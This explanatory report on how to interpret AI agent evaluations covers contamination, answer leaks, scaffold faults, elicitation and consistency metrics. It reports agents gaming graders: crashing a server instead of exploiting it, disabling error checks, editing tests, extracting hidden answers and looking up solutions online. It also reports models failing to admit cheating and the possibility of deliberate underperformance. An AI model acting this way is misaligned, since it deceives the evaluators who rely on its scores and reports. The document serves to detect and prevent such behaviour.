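Even if an agent passes the refund test and the grader made no mistake, the evaluator doesn't know how the agent came to send the customer the money. The agent may know how to process refunds, or it may have guessed, remembered the case from its training, found the answer in a file it wasn't meant to open, or used a route that wouldn't exist in a real shop. Failures are ambiguous too, because the agent may have no method, or something may have kept it from using the one it has.

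### Luck and memory

Luck matters most when there are few possible answers. If half the customers in a test deserve a refund, an agent that tosses a coin will get about half the cases right. Guessing helps much less in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find and submit a secret string called a flag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of past tests and found that every model had tried to guess a flag on at least one of the 40 tasks, but none of the guesses was right. An evaluator can make a refund test harder to pass by guessing if it requires the exact amount and the reason as well as the decision.

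Memory is harder to rule out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination as exposure to evaluation material before testing. Once a benchmark's tasks and solutions are public, they can get into a model's training data and into the prompts and examples that developers build around the model. An agent can then pass from memory, as Kevin did with the vases whose labels he had memorised.

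A nearly perfect score could come from skill, memory or a mixture of the two. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and the leading systems now solve almost every task in the new version. But the tasks come from public software projects, whose programmers published the fixes before the models came out. The new version stops agents from looking up a fix during the test, although a model may already have memorised it.

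One way to separate memory from skill is to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) made this comparison for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on programming tasks in four languages. GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before the cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones, and its Scala score fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, were low and stable. This suggests that memory had helped with Java and Scala, although the low OCaml and Haskell scores also had less room to fall.

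Agents may score lower on newer tasks only because those tasks are harder. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings, therefore compared tasks from before and after a model's cutoff within each level of difficulty. The older tasks gave no consistent advantage. An agent built on o4-mini scored 64.6 on older easy tasks and 42.1 on newer ones, a gap that memory could explain, but it did slightly better on the newer tasks at the medium and hard levels. An agent built on GPT-5 scored almost the same on older and newer easy tasks (61.8 and 61.6). With only 40 tasks in all, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

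*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes a third comparison, from earlier work on o3-mini. The model could still repair most SWE-bench Verified faults in a constrained setting, but it did worse on faults from outside the benchmark, particularly in other programming languages such as C#. Some of that drop may be due to the model being weaker at C# rather than having memorized the benchmark.

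These results vary too much for an evaluator to apply a correction from one benchmark to another. It is probably better to look for signs that the model being tested remembers the tasks being used. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a way to do this for SWE-bench Verified. Experts split each task description into pieces, from broad to specific, and show the model the task's ID and a few of the pieces, but not the code, tests or solution. After each round, they check its output for details of the task that they haven't yet shown it. If they find some, they can ask for more. For the refund test, an evaluator could give the model the name of the test and the customer's first sentence, then check whether its output includes the order number.

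### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can also find the answer during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination, and it can happen even when the model is older than the benchmark. In CAISI's Cybench runs, GPT-5 and o3 found walkthroughs posted online after the original competitions. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair, where the fault was already fixed. CAISI had also left a Cybench flag in a configuration file by mistake, and agents found it.

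NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found three leaks in their own tests. They had run agents five times on each of 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark. GAIA's questions have short factual answers, but finding them can require web searches, calculations and reading attached files. The project's website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, describes the team's later audit of the scaffold and the repairs.

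For each task, the scaffold stored a file called `input.json` with the question and, for the grader's convenience, the correct answer. The agent received only part of this file, but it also had access to the directory containing the full file. The team fixed this by removing the answer from the file.

Many GAIA tasks come with attachments, and the scaffold gave the agent the full path to each one. The path included the folder name `datasets--gaia-benchmark--GAIA`, which revealed that the task came from a well-known benchmark, GAIA, though it didn't contain any answers. The team removed the name from the paths.

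The last leak was on the web. In many cases, the agent went straight to a known copy of the benchmark, such as a Hugging Face page hosting a file called `gaia_validation.jsonl`, to look up the answers. The file paths included the benchmark's name, which may have helped the agent work out what to search for. Many of the tasks require browsing, so the team blocked common sites that host GAIA rather than disconnecting the agent from the internet. This is a reasonable fix, but an agent could still find a copy on a site that isn't blocked.

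The same audit that found agents could pass research tasks without doing the research also found faults in the earlier setup that had made agents fail. Because of one missing software import, the agent couldn't open `.xlsx` spreadsheets and failed every task that had one. It could load some Python packages but not many of their components, and it had a special function for reading files but none for writing them.

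### When cheating decides the score

Sometimes an agent satisfies the grader without doing the task, which CAISI calls grader gaming. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability to make a server hang. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was responding, so it marked the attempt as a success. On a SWE-bench Verified task, o4-mini was supposed to repair a fault that was triggering an error check, but it disabled the check instead.

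Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that, in CAISI's records, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench and at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores those files before grading.

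These records date from 2025 or earlier. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews runs by hand before publishing its capability results, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat.

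If an agent rarely cheats, how the evaluator treats the runs with cheating barely affects the score. The effect was very large when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In some cases, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

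| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That makes sense if the question is how often the agent will do the work as asked. But it treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, even though it might have managed some of them honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate the model's ability, because extracting an answer from hidden code doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. It also puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

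Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about a long time horizon. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, since a run that exploits the grader arguably isn't an attempt at the task. But they also warn against excluding too many runs, and that warning applies here.

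METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They all depend on how well METR detected cheating, and it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

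### Making a success more informative

Using new tasks is the most direct way to prevent an agent from succeeding by remembering a solution, provided someone checks that the tasks are new. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks written by experts, checked each of its tasks against 499,647 records from 93 public datasets for matching code changes, matching task IDs and similar wording. A model then reviewed the closest pairs. None of the tasks duplicated a public one, though a minority involved the same software component. The benchmark's developers also monitor the original projects for published changes that overlap with a solution.

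A private task stops being private if the evaluator publishes it or a developer trains on it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, recommend putting a random string in the test files so that people can later check whether a model's training data included the files. They also suggest generating new versions of a task from a template. If the purchase dates and amounts in a refund test change each time, a memorised answer will usually be wrong.

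Evaluators can also make a task impossible on purpose, so that any pass must come from cheating. NIST describes a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated on most of these tasks. More capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability in its hacking tests, and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

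Someone should also read the trajectories, because asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

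Reading every run by hand takes too long, so CAISI and AISI both use models to search for suspicious ones. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with model reviewers that flag too much, such as every web search, and having people narrow down the results. CAISI's reviewers made fewer mistakes once they had each task's intended solution, and CAISI combines the verdicts of several models. These tools still miss cases, so finding no cheating doesn't prove that none occurred.

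Another precaution is to look for loopholes in a benchmark before testing agents on it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system in which coding agents inspect a benchmark for ways to score without doing the task.

Finally, the evaluator should decide in advance what counts as cheating and include it in the instructions. In its old CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI told agents not to look up any further details of a vulnerability. This seemed to rule out downloading the target software's source code, which a human security researcher would normally do. CAISI also didn't tell agents that they had to use the vulnerability. The new prompt allows agents to download the code but not to look up analyses or ready-made attacks, and it states that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure.

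CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but it lets agents in its hacking tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites. The refund test needs similar decisions about what the agent may use. The job includes reading the shop's help pages but not the test's answer file. It is less obvious whether the agent may look at how a colleague handled the same customer last month.

Setting the rules early also prevents an evaluator from choosing the most convenient score afterwards, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR had a standard rule for handling cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule determined which figure to treat as the usual one, but it didn't make that figure robust.

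### Failures that don't show ignorance

An agent may fail a task because it lacks a single fact. For example, a shop might deduct a 12% restocking fee from refunds, but the test instructions might not mention the fee. An agent that refunds the full price will fail, even if it can do everything else. To find out whether the missing fact caused the failure, the evaluator can tell the agent about the fee and rerun the task.

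Tian and colleagues built 15 tasks around this comparison. Each task had a document of a few kilobytes with private rules, reference tables or small software tools that the agent would need, but not a complete solution. Agents attempted the tasks with and without the document. The instructions were identical in both conditions and never mentioned the document. They referred only to an "established in-house specification" and told the agent to use common conventions if it couldn't find one, so agents without the document would still submit an answer.

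One task was to calculate a product's cost from its parts. A competent accountant could not have guessed all the rules the document specified: a 12% overhead that compounds at each level of assembly, a price of zero for any part with no listed price, and a cost of −1 for circular references.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code scaffold, attempted every task five times in each condition. It passed 51 of 75 runs (68.0%) with the documents and none of 75 without them. On eight tasks, it went from no passes to five out of five, so the missing information convincingly explains those failures. On three others, it failed every run even with the document, so something else must also have been wrong.

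Tian and colleagues tested whether any official-looking document would have helped, for example by making the agent more careful. On the only task they tried, they changed three of the rules in the parts-costing document to plausible but wrong ones, such as an overhead of 15%. Opus failed all five runs with the altered document, although it had passed all five with the correct one.

The researchers also ran each condition only five times, and five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. They had automated checks for leaked rules on only nine of the 15 tasks. They designed most of the rules to be impossible to work out, which partly explains the zero. Without the document, Opus may well have known how to cost a product in general but not how this imaginary company wanted it done. Whether that counts as knowing how to do the task depends on which kind of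 knowledge the evaluator set out to test.

Sometimes a model has the facts it needs but fails because of the scaffold. Tian and colleagues also gave the documents to Qwen3.6-Plus in a different scaffold, OpenCode, and it passed only 17 of 75 runs. It failed all five runs on both the parts-costing task and a task about risky contract clauses. The researchers then tried these two tasks in ordinary conversation, with no files or tools. They asked Qwen to restate the rules from the document, then gave it the data and asked for the final answer. In ten conversations for each task, it stated every rule correctly and got every answer right.

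Qwen could evidently understand the rules and do the calculations. Its failures in the scaffold probably came from trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output. The comparison isn't perfect, because the conversation was an easier setting and the contract task used only a small set of contracts. But it suggests that a developer should work on the scaffold before replacing the model. A company about to buy that agent should still count the failures.

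A short time limit can have a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues allowed ten minutes for each GAIA task and found that Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on the harder ones. A time limit is therefore most likely to cut these agents off on the harder tasks. If a failed run ended at the limit, the evaluator can raise the limit and try again. The original result still matters if the customer won't wait longer than ten minutes.

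Refusals need to be treated separately from other failures, because an agent that declines to write an attack may or may not be able to write one. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI's review of 6,390 test records, reports that refusals and faulty tool use were among the problems that affected the quality of the results. To measure the underlying ability, AISI can have a developer's safety filters switched off for its tests. Scores from those tests measure what the model can do, while scores with the filters on are closer to what the public will get.

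A failure is hardest to interpret when the agent fails on purpose. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's note on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to. This doesn't show that they do so unprompted, but it makes a low score weak evidence of inability if the agent might have a reason to do badly, such as avoiding restrictions that a high score would lead to. Failing easy tasks while passing hard ones is a warning sign, though a faulty tool or an ambiguous instruction can produce the same pattern.

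### How hard the evaluator tried

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance by improving the prompt, tools or settings. Its effects can be larger than the differences between models. In an extreme example from 2026, Qwen went from no passes to a perfect record without any change to the model.

Tian and colleagues cite less dramatic results from the telecom section of τ²-bench. Giving the agent a manual of the procedure's steps raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 34.2% to 51.8% and o4-mini's from 42.1% to 59.4%. By their calculation, the manual enabled GPT-4.1 to complete 53% of the tasks it had previously failed every time. These are older models, but the gain is large enough to change a decision about whether to use an agent.

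The manual may have taught the models steps they didn't know, as well as drawing out what they already knew. To test what an agent can do unaided, an evaluator shouldn't give it the procedure. But if employees will have the manual, the agent should probably have it too. The Qwen conversations show elicitation more clearly, because the model had the same rules in both settings.

Comparing models in the same setup may understate the ability of any model that works best in a different one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, runs all seven of its models in one scaffold, with the default high-effort setting, no system prompt and a limit of 1,000 steps. Tuning each agent separately could avoid this problem, but the scores would then partly reflect how much tuning each one received.

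The right amount of elicitation depends on what the evaluator will do with the score. A shop that plans to use an agent should test it in the scaffold the shop will use. A safety evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to try much harder to elicit it, because someone else may later find a prompt or tool that succeeds.

### Choosing the next check

The table below assumes the evaluator has already checked the grader. An agent can have more than one of these problems at once, so the evaluator should change one thing at a time.

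| Observation | Next check | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passed a task with few possible answers | Repeat the task and require details that a guess wouldn't supply | A success rate near chance suggests guessing |
| The agent passed a public task | Try new tasks of similar difficulty | A clear drop suggests memory |
| The agent passed without the expected work | Search the trajectory for opened answer files and web lookups | If it found the answer, close the leak and run the task again |
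| The agent passed by an unexpected route | Ask whether the route would be acceptable in the real job | If so, accept it. If not, block it and run the task again |
| The agent passed a new task by a sound method | Repeat the task and vary its conditions | Continued success is evidence of know-how |
| The agent gave a sensible answer that broke a local rule | Supply the rule, then try a wrong version of it | Success with only the correct rule suggests that the agent lacked a fact |
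| The agent hit a tool error or produced badly formatted output | Repair the scaffold, or put the same data in a plain conversation | Success suggests that the scaffold was at fault |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | Raise the limit | Success shows that the agent has a method but needs a larger budget |
| The agent refused | Check whether the policy required refusal. If not, test with the filters off where this is safe and authorised | Report the refusal rate separately from the success rate |
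| The agent failed easy tasks but passed harder ones | Read the trajectories and look for a reason to do badly | If deliberate underperformance remains plausible, treat the failure as inconclusive |
| The agent failed with the facts, working tools and enough time | Try other prompts and another scaffold | Repeated failure is good evidence that the agent lacks a working method |

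## Repeating the task and measuring consistency

An agent that passes a refund task today may fail the same task tomorrow, because language models usually pick each token partly at random, simulated customers word things differently, and websites change. Evaluators can remove much of the models' randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next token every time. But tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Evaluators therefore have to run a task several times to find out how often an agent succeeds at it.

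### At least once or every time

Two common scores for repeated runs of a task are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.8, pass@5 is 0.9997 and pass^5 is 0.33.

Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can test five patches and keep the one that works. It also suits a safety evaluator looking for a dangerous capability. For an agent that issues a shop's refunds, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is usually the better measure, because the shop can't discard the attempts that paid the wrong amount.

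The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Any k of the n runs are as good a sample as any other k. Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 runs and k = 3. There are 120 groups of three runs. All three runs succeeded in 4 of these groups, so pass^3 is about 3%. All three failed in 20 groups, so the other 100 contain at least one success and pass@3 is about 83%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.4 would give 6.4%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

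Both formulas need at least k runs. With exactly five runs, the estimate of pass^5 for a single task is either 0 or 1, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly on measures of consistency. For example, one agent might always solve the same eight of ten tasks and always fail the other two, while another solves each of the ten with probability 0.8.

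| Agent | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Erratic | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

The steady agent seems to know how to do eight of the tasks, and a shop could identify the other two and give them to a person. The shop couldn't rely on the erratic agent for any of the tasks, even though it is able to do them all.

People sometimes estimate pass^k by raising an agent's average accuracy to the power k. For the erratic agent this gives the right answer, 0.8^5 = 0.33. For the steady agent it also gives 0.33, but the true figure is 0.80. An agent that always solves half the tasks and solves the rest 60% of the time also has an accuracy of 0.8, and its pass^5 is (1 + 0.6^5) / 2, or 0.54. The shortcut understates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty, because the agent succeeds repeatedly on easy tasks much more often than its average accuracy suggests.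 The matching shortcut for pass@k overstates it. The evaluator should calculate the measure for each task first and then average the results.

The shortcut does give the chance that an agent will handle a series of randomly drawn cases without a mistake. If the next five customers bring cases drawn at random from the ten, that chance is 0.33 with either agent. pass^k measures repeated success on the same case, so a shop that wants to know how often it will get through a day without a mistake needs the average accuracy instead.

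### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures how closely repeated runs of the same task match in whether they succeed or fail. For a task with an observed success rate of p̂, Rabanser and colleagues score it as (2p̂ − 1)², then average the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The steady agent above has a true outcome consistency of 1, and the erratic agent has 0.36.

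An agent can get a high outcome consistency score by failing every time. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker passes 16.7% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5, which passes 71.1%. Outcome consistency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the agent's accuracy.

The first published formula was wrong. In March 2026, Princeton University's *Methodology* gave the score as 1 − s²/(p̂(1 − p̂)), where s² is the sample variance of a task's results, which divides by K − 1 instead of K, the number of runs. For pass/fail results, s² equals K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂), so with five runs the ratio was 1.25 on every task where the runs disagreed. The score for each of those tasks was −0.25, which the program replaced with zero. An agent that passed four runs out of five therefore got the same zero as one that passed three. In effect, the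 overall score was the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed.

Four readers independently pointed out the mistake. Princeton attributes it to the K − 1, but only replacing that with K would have made the ratio exactly 1 and left the score at zero. The correction works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance that pass/fail results can have at any success rate. The score simplifies to (2p̂ − 1)².

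The new formula describes the runs that actually took place, which is what Princeton intends. As an estimate of how the agent will behave in future, it is too high when there are few runs, because a handful of runs will often agree by luck. On average it gives

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

For the erratic agent with five runs, that is 0.36 + 0.128, or about 0.49. An agent that passes or fails at random has a true consistency of zero but will score 0.20 on average.

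Counting pairs of runs removes this bias. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna et al., 2026) estimates consistency as the average similarity across all pairs of an agent's outputs. With pass/fail results, two runs are similar if they have the same result. If A is the share of pairs that agree, 2A − 1 is an unbiased estimate of (2p − 1)². For example, four successes and one failure make ten pairs, six of which agree, so the estimate is 0.20, while the uncorrected formula gives 0.36.

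With five runs per task, a published score C converts to (5C − 1) / 4. This lowers GPT-5.5's outcome consistency from 0.71 to 0.64 and the lowest score on the tracker from 0.55 to 0.44. All the agents look less consistent after the conversion, but their order stays the same.

### Different routes to the same result

Runs can reach the same outcome through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues compare the proportions of each type of action in two runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the proportions are the same. They also compare the order of actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one run's list of actions into the other's, then dividing by the length of the longer list. For each measure, the consistency score is 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs.

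Suppose an agent looks up the customer, the order and the policy, then pays the refund and sends a message. In another run, it looks up the order before the customer. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in a list of five actions, so the score for sequence is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

All 15 agents on the tracker score higher for consistency in the mix of actions they take (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" gap and take it as a sign of unstable planning. But part of the gap comes from how the paper defines the scores. The order score depends on how many edits it takes to turn one list of actions into another, so a change in the mix lowers both scores, while a change in order alone lowers only the order score. Under these definitions, the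 order score can never be higher than the mix score.

Some changes in the sequence of steps are harmless. An agent can look up the customer before or after the order, but it should always verify the customer's identity before paying. A general similarity score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change, so the evaluator should check the required sequences directly.

Raj and colleagues suggest giving more weight to differences near the end of a run. They argue that an agent may reasonably explore at the start, but variation that persists to the end suggests that it is still unsure. This weighting seems useful for choosing which runs to read, but it is less useful for measuring harm, because an agent can make its worst mistake in the first step, for example by opening the wrong customer's account.

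Varied routes can also be a good sign. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with several routes may cope better with obstacles, so they let evaluators leave trajectory consistency out of the total score. Auditors and regulators may still want the agent to follow the same procedure each time. The Princeton researchers also find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. This is plausible, but a small model can also be consistent because it keeps failing.

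To find out whether variation reflects several methods, the evaluator can group the runs by the action meant to deliver the result. Suppose an agent passes 15 of 20 runs at one refund task. It refunded by card in 12 runs, all successful, and by bank transfer in the other 8, of which only 3 succeeded. The agent has one method that works and another that mostly doesn't, although it looks erratic from its 75% pass rate alone. It would probably do much better if the shop told it always to use the card. If the bank transfers had succeeded too, the variation would be evidence that it knows two methods. Runs that differ only in the order of the lookups are not evidence of more than one method.

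### The Princeton study

The largest set of consistency scores comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the GAIA questions and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench five times. They set the temperature to zero for every model that supported that setting.

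The study uses twelve measures in four groups, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The ranges below come from the tracker and are averaged across the two benchmarks.

| Group | Measure | What it compares or counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Successes and failures across runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Trajectory, mix | Types of action across runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Trajectory, order | Sequence of actions across runs | 0.58–0.78 |
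| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls across runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures against normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats against normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions against normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
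| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes against confidence in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Squared error of the stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | Severity of the violations that occurred | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with only the Brier score used for predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

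The main finding is that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The same agent's consistency can also differ considerably between the two benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other.

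Agents were least consistent in their outcomes and use of resources. The resource score is e raised to minus the average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A score of 0.68 means that costs and times typically varied by about 39% of their average from run to run, and 0.81 means about 21%. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily with task difficulty, although one might expect it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents should nearly always pass easy tasks and fail hard ones.

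Most agents scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults and format changes, but the fault test was mild. It injected a fault into 20% of calls, and the published code then retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls, so an agent that couldn't handle faults at all might still do well. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice.

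Rewording the instructions separated the models more clearly. GPT-4o rewrote each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools leave few ways to act on a misreading, while a misreading can lead a research agent to run a completely different search.

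Agents' stated confidence has moved closer to their actual success rates, but it is still a poor predictor of which tasks they will fail. Newer models also break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tests.

The study may overstate reliability because it ran agents at a temperature of zero, which reduces variation, while an agent tuned for accuracy may need a higher temperature. Other limits could skew the results in either direction. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and its safety scores depend on GPT-4o as judge. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is subjective.

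In late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still listed the same 15 agents. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any other model released after May, so it can't show whether reliability is still lagging. Princeton's *HAL*, a more general agent leaderboard, has also paused adding new models.

### Whether capable agents become reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues think that reliability needs its own measures, despite the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They agree that an agent that passes every task every time is perfectly consistent and can truthfully say that it is certain to succeed. But they think agents are too far from this limit for the objection to matter, and they expect the gap to remain because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

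Measuring outcome consistency separately adds little when an agent's accuracy is close to 100%. If an agent's average accuracy is a, and a is at least 50%, its true outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy this minimum is only 0.36, so agents with the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, which leaves little room for agents to differ.

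Agents on the tracker with similar accuracy can differ in reliability. Two agents pass about half their tasks but have outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67. Two others pass about 28% but have predictability scores of 0.59 and 0.46. Half the weight in each average comes from only 26 airline tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise.

If an agent already passes 99% of the shop's own cases, its evaluator can probably skip measuring outcome consistency. The case for skipping robustness measures is weaker, because high accuracy under one set of conditions doesn't guarantee the same accuracy with new wording or a different database.

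### Error bars for repeated runs

Five runs at each of ten tasks don't give fifty independent pieces of evidence about how an agent will do on new tasks. Suppose the steady agent passes all five runs at eight tasks and fails all five at the other two. The usual formula for a proportion, applied to all 50 runs, gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. That is too small, because the repeated runs only confirmed the first result at each task.

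The remedy is to calculate a success rate for each task, then get the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of these rates by the square root of the number of tasks. For the steady agent, that gives 0.42 / √10, or 13 percentage points, more than twice the naive figure. For the erratic agent, the rates differ only by chance, so the two methods give about the same answer.

The same procedure works for pass^k and outcome consistency. Raj and colleagues use it for their pairwise measure, calculating one score per task and estimating the error from the spread of those scores. They also offer a significance test for whether an agent is perfectly consistent. The test seems unnecessary for pass/fail results, because a single disagreement between runs shows that the agent isn't perfectly consistent.

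To compare two agents on the same tasks, the evaluator should take the difference between their rates on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation from some tasks being harder for both agents. Tasks can also be related. For example, twenty refund tasks generated from one template may all depend on the same rule. The evaluator should then average over the template's versions first and treat the template as the unit.

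If an agent passes every run, the spread and the calculated error are both zero, but the agent could still fail on another run. Estimating the rate of rare failures requires a different calculation. If the shop only ever handles the ten cases in the test, those cases aren't a sample of a larger set, so the spread between them adds no uncertainty and only the variation between runs matters.

### More tasks or more runs

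The choice between more tasks and more runs depends on where the variation comes from. Let B be the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and W the average variance between runs at the same task. With M tasks and n runs at each, the standard error of the average accuracy is

√((B + W/n) / M)

B + W = a(1 − a), where a is the average accuracy. W = (1 − C) / 4, where C is the true outcome consistency. For an agent with an accuracy of 0.80 and a consistency of 0.84, W is 0.04 and B is 0.12. The table shows what such an evaluator could do with 200 runs.

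| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of accuracy | Largest k for pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.8 points | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.7 points | 2 |
| 40 | 5 | 5.7 points | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.9 points | 10 |

Running 200 different tasks once each is best for estimating average accuracy alone. But measuring consistency requires at least two runs per task, because one run isn't enough to distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one.

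Good tasks are also expensive, because someone has to write and check them. If a task costs T and a run costs R, running each task about √((T/R) × (W/B)) times gives the most precise estimate of accuracy for a given budget. For the agent above, this works out to five runs per task if writing a task costs as much as 75 runs. An evaluator who knows neither W nor B could estimate both from a pilot of perhaps twenty tasks with three runs each.

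The number of runs should be the same for every task, or at least not depend on the results. Evaluators are often tempted to rerun only the failures, in case something odd caused them. If they keep the better result, the reported accuracy becomes pass@2, which for the erratic agent is 96%.

### 50% and 80% time horizons

METR publishes time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model makes about eight runs. METR then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the time a skilled human needs gets longer. The curve has the form

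success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

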